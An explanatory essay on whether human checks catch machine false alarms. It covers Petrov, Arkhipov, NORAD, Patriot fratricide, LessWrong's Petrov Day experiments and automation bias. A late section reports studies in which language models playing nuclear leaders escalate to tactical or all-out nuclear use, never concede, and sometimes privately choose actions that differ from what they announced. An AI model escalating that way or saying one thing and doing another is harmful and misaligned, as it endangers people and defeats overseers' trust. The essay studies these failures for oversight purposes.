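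The claim that people will catch false alarms is about a proportion. Estimating it requires knowing about all the serious false alarms, including the ones that officers wrongly believed. Most of the famous cases are famous because the officer succeeded, so the list would look much the same whether officers catch 60 percent of false alarms or 99 percent. The airliner inquiries cover only wrong decisions, and combining them with the famous cases does not produce a rate either.

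NORAD's log is the best public record for this purpose because it included alarms regardless of their outcome. But it contains only a few failures inside the warning system, which are rare and matter most here.

Exercises could supply some of the missing evidence. If commanders gave crews realistic false alarms without warning and recorded every response, they would have a record of both successes and failures. They would still not know how crews who believed their families had half an hour to live would behave.

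### How people react to a near miss

Experiments suggest that people who run dangerous systems often take the wrong lesson from near misses. In one of several experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had made questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were always the same, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a design flaw caused trouble but the craft escaped damage by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

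In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a likely dust storm. They knew a severe storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

Both groups still said that the risk was 40 percent, although it would have been sensible to lower that figure after several safe drives if it was only a guess. The people who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with the danger, but they did not think the storm was less likely to wreck the rover.

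A game with an imaginary rover is very different from work in a missile-warning centre, where staff train for years and know how serious a mistake could be. The reaction to the NORAD alerts was mixed. In November 1979 Harold Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed", describing the alert as one would a success. The following June he called the false warnings "very serious", and NORAD had a separate test centre running within months.

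Later experiments may help explain the difference. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost occurred took more precautions. The experiments covered several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and the pattern held for people with different amounts of experience.

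Based on these findings, an exaggerated story about one man saving the world might make people more careful than an accurate account of four command posts comparing their screens. Radchenko partly agrees, calling the belief that the world stood on the brink in 1962 a "useful memory" so long as it does not paralyse people. But if the story convinces people that someone will always be there to refuse, they may worry less about the equipment that raised the alarm.

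## How the stories became standard examples

Few people outside the Soviet military had heard of Vasily Arkhipov or Stanislav Petrov before the 1990s. Both are now standard examples in writing about nuclear risk and, more recently, about AI. Writers usually tell their stories more simply than the evidence supports.

### How the two stories came out

Alexander Mozgovoi published the submarine story in 1995 in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, and the submarine commanders tried for years to suppress it. According to the National Security Archive, public debate began with a conference the Archive organised in Havana in October 2002, where Thomas Blanton said that Arkhipov had saved the world. The attention led Vadim Orlov and Ryurik Ketov to say more. The Archive now writes that the episode has inspired "many sensationalist accounts", many of which repeat Blanton's phrase.

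On 23 October 2012 the American public broadcaster PBS showed *The Man Who Saved the World*, a documentary about Arkhipov that mixed interviews with acted scenes. Ketov and Arkhipov's widow, Olga, spoke in it, and National Geographic reports that both had heard the story from Arkhipov himself. In October 2017 the Future of Life Institute gave its first Future of Life Award, worth $50,000, to Arkhipov's family.

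Arkhipov died in 1998, before the conference, the film and the award. In his one known public talk, he left out his own part in the outcome. Olga said he rarely spoke of the voyage because he felt nobody had appreciated what the crew went through.

Petrov became famous during his lifetime. After Colonel-General Votintsev disclosed the false alarm, David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for the *Washington Post* in February 1999, and Hoffman's later book, *The Dead Hand*, won a Pulitzer Prize. The Association of World Citizens, a San Francisco peace group, gave Petrov an award in 2004 and honoured him again at the United Nations in January 2006. He received the Dresden Peace Prize in 2013, and a 2014 Danish film about him was also called *The Man Who Saved the World*. Throughout, he continued to say that he had only done his job. He died in May 2017, but the news took four months to spread abroad.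 The Future of Life Institute gave him its award posthumously in 2018.

The Russian government was less enthusiastic about the 2006 ceremony. Its mission to the United Nations said in a press release that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several sources, such as radars, satellites and intelligence. The diplomats had an obvious interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but Podvig later reached a similar conclusion from other evidence.

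### What the retellings added

Accounts differ on the origin of the three-man vote aboard B-59. In Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), Michael Krepon, co-founder of a Washington research institute, wrote that the three officers had privately agreed to decide for themselves if they could not reach Moscow, and to fire only if all agreed. National Geographic instead described the vote as a standing rule. Both writers may have been explaining a detail they took from the same press reports. Krepon warned that oral histories are only as reliable as people's memories, and asked readers to correct him.

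Robert Krulwich's National Geographic article also changed the scene. Krulwich concedes that nobody will know exactly what Arkhipov told the captain, but then has him argue that the charges were falling to the left and right and always missing, so they had to be signals. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov did recognise an American signal, but from the conning tower, after the submarine had surfaced. Moving that recognition underwater makes the outcome depend on a long debate that Arkhipov won. The article omits the blocked stairway and Orlov's statement that the captain controlled his own temper.

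Writers have changed Petrov's story by making him more powerful and more disobedient. An early example is a September 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety writer. *Petrov Day* (Kimer, 2007) reposted part of it two days later. Yudkowsky wrote that Petrov judged the alarm false "based solely" on his belief that nobody would attack with five missiles, which leaves out the satellite pictures, the equipment checks and Petrov's distrust of a new system. Yudkowsky also wrote that the military reprimanded Petrov for not following procedure, whereas Petrov spoke of errors in a logbook.

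In August 2026 the television news site i24NEWS went further with its headline, *The Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and prevented nuclear war* (2026). No account of that night mentions an order that Petrov disobeyed.

### Petrov Day

In his post, Yudkowsky proposed 26 September as Petrov Day and asked readers to take a minute to not destroy the world. The idea took hold on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members often write about the dangers of AI. In October 2011, another member proposed a Vasili Arkhipov Day, but it did not become a comparable tradition.

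People mostly celebrate Petrov Day in small gatherings, with candles and readings from a booklet about the history of civilisation. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) describes a harder version in which the hosts put a large red button in the room. If anyone presses it, the ceremony ends and everyone goes home in silence. Sometimes two gatherings pair up, and each has a button that ends the other's ceremony.

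In 2025 LessWrong carried an illustrated version of the ceremony and announcements of gatherings in Berkeley, including one at Lighthaven, a conference venue. *2025 Petrov day speech* (2025) called Petrov "a great man who saved the world".

*A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) describes how a user called laniakea combined four earlier booklets into one that takes 60 to 80 minutes to read through. Laniakea cut many of the extracts from AI research papers so that friends with no interest in AI risk could enjoy the evening. For 2026, laniakea added material on the expiry of New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia; the contributions of OpenAI's models to open mathematical problems; and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

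### The button on LessWrong

From 2019, the forum's staff ran their own experiment on Petrov Day. LessWrong's *Petrov Day* lists the events up to 2024, and the details come from the organisers' reports. "Karma" is the score users earn when others vote for what they write.

| Year | What the organisers set up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 users received codes that could take down the front page for 24 hours | Nobody used a code |
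| 2020 | 270 users received codes | One user entered his, and the page went down |
| 2021 | 100 users of LessWrong and 100 of the EA Forum, a sister site, could take down each other's home page | Nobody used a code |
| 2022 | Users could press a button anonymously if their karma was above a threshold, which fell during the day | Users took the page down twice |
| 2023 | No button; a poll on the most important virtue of Petrov Day, then an offer to override the result | The first person to accept had voted for avoiding actions that endanger civilisation |
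| 2024 | Ten volunteers played generals who could launch, and two played warning officers | Nobody launched |

In 2020 each code was personal, so that everyone would know who had used it. About three hours after the start, a user named Chris Leong received a message from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". It said that he was one of 30 people chosen for a second stage, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his about seven minutes later. The message was a trick, and his code took the page down.

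Leong could have checked whether the instructions were real. Pace had sent the real ones both by email and through the site, while the false ones came only through the site, from a different sender. Leong considered asking in the public discussion but doubted that anyone would answer in time. Checking through a second channel would have revealed the trick, much as checking the direct sensor feeds revealed that NORAD's data was false. Two site administrators had received the same message and could have warned him, but they were asleep.

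Participants disagreed about the lesson. One thought it was never to launch for any reason. Another objected that if the enemy knows you will never launch, nothing deters him from attacking first. Several were more struck by how little effort the trick had taken. One pointed out that although only 270 people had codes, anyone who could fool one of them had indirect access. That observation is the most useful for a real command system. Leong said he had treated the exercise as a game, one he had not asked to join. An administrator replied that he was disappointed, because he regarded it as practice in a kind of trust that is hard to achieve.

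The main criticism of the exercise was that it rewards conformity. Commenters on *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) pointed out that Petrov became known for refusing to do what others expected and suffered for it. Participants on LessWrong were expected to leave the button alone, and the organisers promised to name anyone who pressed it. *Clarifying the Petrov Day Exercise*, by a code holder on the EA Forum, proposed letting people choose whether to take part.

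Some organisers agreed with parts of this. A LessWrong staff member who posts as Ruby considered the 2021 exercise a failure even though nobody pressed anything. In *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), Ruby wrote that the team had not found 200 people who wanted to belong to such a community. The EA Forum's *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) apologised to anyone the exercise had upset.

The 2022 failure resembled the NORAD alerts more than Petrov's. Ruby explains in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) that the button was meant to work at first only for users with more than 2,300 karma. Ruby had written the code in a rush before leaving for a conference, and an error made the button also work for users with exactly zero karma. One of them took the page down in less than three hours. It might have happened sooner if the staff had not forgotten, for the first hour, to publish the code that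 the button needed. They restored the page, and the next afternoon someone with 200 to 299 karma pressed the button too.

Ruby joked that people with more than 300 karma must be the kind who do not destroy the world. A commenter replied that the culprit might have had far more karma and waited to avoid suspicion. Others noted that many eligible users in Europe had been asleep. The organisers had more or less expected the page to go down and wanted to see how long it would take.

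The 2024 game was the most similar to Petrov's job. Arnold (2024), in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*, describes two imaginary countries, each with five generals and one warning officer. Every hour, the officers saw an unreliable count of incoming missiles and had ten minutes to report whether an attack was under way. They reported "all clear" every time the organisers asked.

The official result looks better than it should because an accident removed the most dangerous moment of the game. Early in the day, a software fault unrelated to the game took the whole site down. While it was down, one officer told an organiser to report an attack if the next count was above a certain number. The organisers, unaware of this, decided to skip that hour. They later calculated that the instruction would have had about a 40 percent chance of producing a false report of attack.

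The same officer later decided to report "all clear" regardless of the count, because the generals had promised to tell each other if anyone launched. Another participant worked out that this was the best strategy anyway, since at most one of up to seven reports could be a real attack and the displays were too unreliable to outweigh those odds. The strategy makes sense for winning points, but an officer who follows it will miss every real attack. Arnold thought afterwards that the game should have offered a much larger reward for correctly reporting an attack than for an all-clear.

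### How campaigners use the stories

Groups that want fewer weapons on alert, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, cite Petrov's alarm and the NORAD alerts to support de-alerting (changing missiles so that nobody can fire them within minutes) and a commitment never to launch on warning. They argue that false alarms will recur, and that the safest course is to remove the option of firing before anyone knows whether a warning is real.

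The argument for taking missiles off alert is that false alarms happen and a government might act on one. It does not depend on whether Petrov saved the world. Podvig has argued for taking them off alert even though he thinks no launch would have followed in 1983.

Arkhipov's story is a poor example for these policies, because keeping land-based missiles off alert would have made no difference to a submarine with a torpedo ready to load. Keeping such weapons off ships, or locking them, would address that danger more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991, four years before Mozgovoi's article, to remove most tactical nuclear weapons from their ships and submarines. A comment in *How would you run the Petrov Day game* concludes more broadly from both men's stories that "there should be no button at all".

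AI-safety writers draw two lessons from the stories. One is to keep a person between a machine's output and an irreversible act, which fits Petrov's case well. The other concerns an individual's duty inside an organisation. Pace wrote in 2024 that the virtue of Petrov Day is taking ultimate responsibility for one's own actions, rather than "just following orders". He argued that an organisation of such people would behave ethically because each would inspect what they were asked to do. Some who observe Petrov Day use it to ask whether their own work makes a catastrophe more likely, and to stop that work if it does.

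Arkhipov is a closer model than Petrov for an employee who disagrees with a company's plans. Arkhipov reportedly opposed a colleague of equal rank who was about to act, while Petrov reported to superiors who wanted his opinion. Pace's own 2020 account obscures this difference because it says Petrov's job was to report the five missiles as an attack.

A government with a large nuclear arsenal can also use the story. On 1 October 2026 Vladimir Putin told it at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual forum in Russia. He said any algorithm would have treated five launches as a clear reason to strike back, but an experienced officer doubted the signal and was right. According to Telyashev (2026), writing for the state news site Vesti, Putin praised people's intuition and ability to find unusual solutions.

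Russian reports again exaggerated Petrov's role. Mamrov (2026), also for Vesti, wrote that Petrov chose not to start the procedure for a retaliatory strike, though only the General Staff could start it. The television channel Zvezda, in *Путин вспомнил спасшего мир ракетчика Петрова* ("Putin recalled the missile officer Petrov, who saved the world"), implied that anyone in his position could have ordered a launch. Twenty years earlier, Russian diplomats had denied that one person or one warning system could have had such an effect.

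Putin's phrase "any algorithm" is too broad. The Soviet computer rated the false warning as highly reliable, but a program instructed to wait for radar confirmation would not have recommended a launch that night. Mamrov also reported that the Russian army was already actively using weapons with AI in Ukraine.

### Why one person, and whether it matters

Almost nobody tells stories about the American duty officers of 1979 and 1980, partly because the records do not name them. Petrov and Orlov could describe their fear to journalists, while the public learned about the NORAD alerts mainly through memos and congressional reports.

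The prizes and films that commemorate such events also favour individuals, because they need a recipient or a central character. Krepon thought Arkhipov should have been *Time* magazine's Man of the Year for 1962, an honour that would be hard to give to the participants in a conference call among four command posts. A ceremony about refusal likewise needs a choice that each guest can imagine facing alone, such as whether to press a red button.

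The simple version has merit because people remember it, and some go on to learn more. Krepon used it to send readers to Scott Sagan's study of accidents in the nuclear forces. The story also gives people under pressure an example to think of. Someone about to pass on a doubtful warning may get more help from remembering Petrov than from a diagram of the Soviet command system.

Crediting one man's character with preventing a war can lead people to look for more such men, when the repairs that followed NORAD's false alerts probably did more to prevent another false alert. A legend is also easy to attack. Someone who learns that Petrov had no launch button may conclude that the danger was invented too, although the false alarm was real.

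The LessWrong experiments offer a little evidence about whether knowing the story changes behaviour. The 2020 code holders knew it well, and the organisers had chosen them for their trustworthiness, but one still acted on an urgent false message without checking it. He believed he was preventing harm, as an officer who confirmed a false alarm would. However, only a web page was at stake, and he might have taken longer to decide about a missile launch.

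An accurate version can be nearly as short as the legend: a satellite system reported missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty told his superiors that the report was false. This keeps the points that arms-control and AI-safety writers need, that the machine was wrong and that a person had the time and standing to say so. It leaves out the claim that he prevented a war, which the evidence does not support.

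## Whether a human check can work at machine speed

The warning officers in these cases had minutes to decide that an alarm was false. Computers can detect an object, classify it and recommend a response in seconds, and some air defence systems have worked this way for decades. Whether a person could catch an error at that pace depends on what made the earlier checks work.

### What the successful checks had

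The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had several advantages:

- They had minutes to spare for checking the evidence.
- They could consult a source that the fault had not affected, such as the direct sensor data in the American alerts.
- They knew enough about the wider situation to judge what a real attack should look like.
- Their superiors had reason to listen, since assessing warnings was part of their job.
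- No missile would fire if they did nothing.

An officer who froze or could not decide would not have launched anything. The default was less cautious for SAC's bomber crews, who started their engines on doubtful data in June 1980.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries of Patriot, a ground-based system for destroying missiles and aircraft, shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator approves, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

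In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains where the automatic mode came from. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

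The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As the plane began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

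That finding comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which also shows that the battery crew had little other information. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves with an automatic coded reply, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

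The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered the many types available around the world. The inquiry thought it should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, because they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had misread a correct display, the Patriot crew correctly read a display that was wrong, so stricter obedience would not have saved the Tornado.

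After the accident, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this arrangement failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

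A person had carried out the new step without realising that he was in effect giving the order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign, so the two mistaken shots amounted to about one per 20,000 flights. But Patriot batteries engaged only 11 targets, including nine Iraqi missiles, all of which they probably stopped. The two mistakes therefore made up 18 percent of engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. As with missile warnings in peacetime, the share was high because real attacks were so rare.

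The board thought that a largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it advised giving operators more control. That control could be dangerous if many missiles arrived at once. Hawley accepts that operators who tried to check each one would be overwhelmed. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. The units shot down no more allied aircraft, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so the rule went untested. Hawley notes that approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile.

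### When operators trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence or judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be. Horowitz and Kahn compared participants' reliance on the advice with their knowledge and experience of AI.

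People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed members of the public, who may respond differently from a missile crew with a minute to decide. They note that relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification in practice, and they see no reason to expect those personnel to differ from the public. If they are right, a short course could leave operators at the most dangerous level of knowledge, where they trust the machine but don't know its weaknesses.

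According to Hawley, something like this happened with Patriot. The automatic mode seemed to work well in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. Years later, one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

Even well-trained operators find it hard to stay alert. An American general described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching a machine that is almost always right and stepping in when it is wrong. NORAD's officers had a similar problem but got more practice, since they held about four routine missile conferences a day in 1979.

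Operators also need to know how the machine reached its answer. Podvig concluded in 2023 from the alerts of June 1980 that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He asked readers to imagine the screen showing an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had produced its assessment.

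A mistaken AI assessment could also be coherent, plausible and identical at every post, unlike the erratic numbers of 1980. That would remove two of the officers' best reasons for doubt. But Podvig does not treat AI as a special case. Computers have long processed the information behind nuclear decisions, and he thinks the design of the command network and its built-in assumptions matter more than the kind of software.

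### A pause that no person ordered

Some failures develop too fast for anyone to intervene. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered much of the loss in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. Regulators traced the crash to a fund manager's automated program selling a very large number of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index.

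At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the contract reopened at about 1,056 points and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official report, says that selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so prices recovered before anyone had corrected the original cause.

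No person could have recognised the problem and stopped the market that quickly. But people had decided in advance, when they had time to think, what would trigger the pause and how long it would last.

The safeguard covered only the futures contract, while a second crisis was developing in individual shares. The following month, regulators approved a rule for these shares too, which CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a five-minute halt on every American exchange when a share price moves 10 percent within five minutes. Official advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Share-index futures now pause for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit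 Breakers*.

It is easier to pause a market than a war. An exchange can stop every buyer and seller at once, and a few seconds without trading do little harm. A country that pauses its response does not stop the missiles flying toward it. The flash crash is therefore a reason for an automatic delay before a nuclear launch if enough of the country's forces can survive an attack, but it offers little help to a battery with a missile one minute away.

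### Whether a machine could hold back

If people are too slow to refuse, a machine might be able to refuse for them, but early research on language models was discouraging. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

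Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

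| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a severe nuclear option in both cases, however. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions in any game, even when it was losing.

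Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the increase.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and each model answered every version of every scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was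 also the most likely to choose no escalation.

These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. A model with an independent 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision would choose it at least once in 20 decisions about 32 percent of the time.

Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a machine as a safety check. Five runs of the same escalation prompt all produced the same choice only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the scenario made North Korea the decision-maker. Three models chose them more often when the prompt said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. A majority vote across several runs would reduce random variation, but an error from the model's training would probably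 affect every run.

Neither study measures how well a model can tell a false warning from a real one, which is what the officers of 1979 and 1983 had to do. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios have no correct answers, and Payne had models play leaders trying to win a contest. A model that escalates in that role might still detect the conflict when a satellite reports missiles but a working radar shows none. Both studies used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

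A simple refusal may not require a language model. An ordinary program could block a launch until a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. Officers could understand the program completely and test it in advance. But it would also block a justified launch if an enemy had destroyed that sensor, so someone would need the authority to override it.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together when they met in Peru in November 2024.

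The following month, Congress passed a defence act with a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This protects human control over the last steps of a launch, but does not specify how much of the warning assessment a machine may do before the president decides.

Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the talks produced a channel between the two governments on AI safety.

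After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026), but he did not single out nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

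The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have satisfied a promise to keep humans "involved". American policy already required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined it. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. A more useful promise would specify what information the person must have, how long they must have to consider it, and what happens if they do nothing.

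Governments may also be tempted to give machines more control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when backed by an automated system, because people then have less chance to back down. They would also have less chance to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

### Where minutes remain

Faster computers do not shorten a missile's flight time, so leaders would usually still have minutes to consider a warning. Software could give them more of that time by identifying a falling rocket body sooner. Much of the pressure to decide within those minutes comes from plans to launch before the first warhead lands, and governments can change those plans.

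A Patriot crew cannot change how soon a missile will reach its battery. Cyber operations, in which one side breaks into or disrupts another's computers, can leave even less time to respond.

| Condition | Nuclear launch order | Air defence | Defence against a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to spare | Usually, but perhaps not in a submarine attack | Sometimes only one | Often none |
| An independent source | Satellites and radars | Other units, if communications work | Records on computers that the intruder has not reached |
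| Grasp of the wider situation | Possible through conference calls | Poor for an isolated battery | Difficult while the attack is under way |
| Authority to be heard | Strong at the warning centres | The crew may make the decision itself | Software may act before anyone is consulted |
| What happens if nobody acts | No launch | Depends on the mode | Depends on the software's settings |

In cyber defence, the first response can often be automatic because it is reversible. If a program disconnects a healthy computer by mistake, someone can reconnect it. An automatic counterattack would be much riskier because the program might misidentify the attacker or damage systems that the other side uses for missile warning. NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, so an automated cyber operation that disabled a warning sensor could make a nuclear false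 alarm more believable.

### Ways to keep the useful conditions

A slower default would help most where waiting is least dangerous. For nuclear forces, this means planning to wait for confirmation and keeping enough weapons safe from a first strike to make waiting acceptable. For Patriot, it could mean using semi-automatic mode in ordinary conditions and automatic mode only during a large missile attack. The F-18 case also shows that operators must know which mode is on and what their next command will do, because keeping a launcher on standby is a poor safeguard if the order to prepare it is, in practice, also the order to fire.

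Independent sensors help only if their data stay separate until a person has seen them. If one AI system combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment, one error could make both sources appear to agree. Officers could instead see the original readings beside the system's conclusion, as SAC's duty officers did in 1980. A battery or command post also needs a working link to someone with different information, and the crew that fired on the Tornado did not have such a link.

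Automatic pauses are safest when a machine can delay an irreversible step but cannot take one. Even then, a mistaken pause could hold up a justified response, and an enemy might learn to trigger a pause with contradictory data. A fixed time limit would reduce this danger, as would letting several people at different posts end the pause together. For missiles in flight, the pause would have to end well before the first expected impact, or it would amount to a decision to wait for detonations.

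None of these measures will work well if operators have never practised disagreeing with the machine. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications and has included incidents like the two shootdowns in their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.
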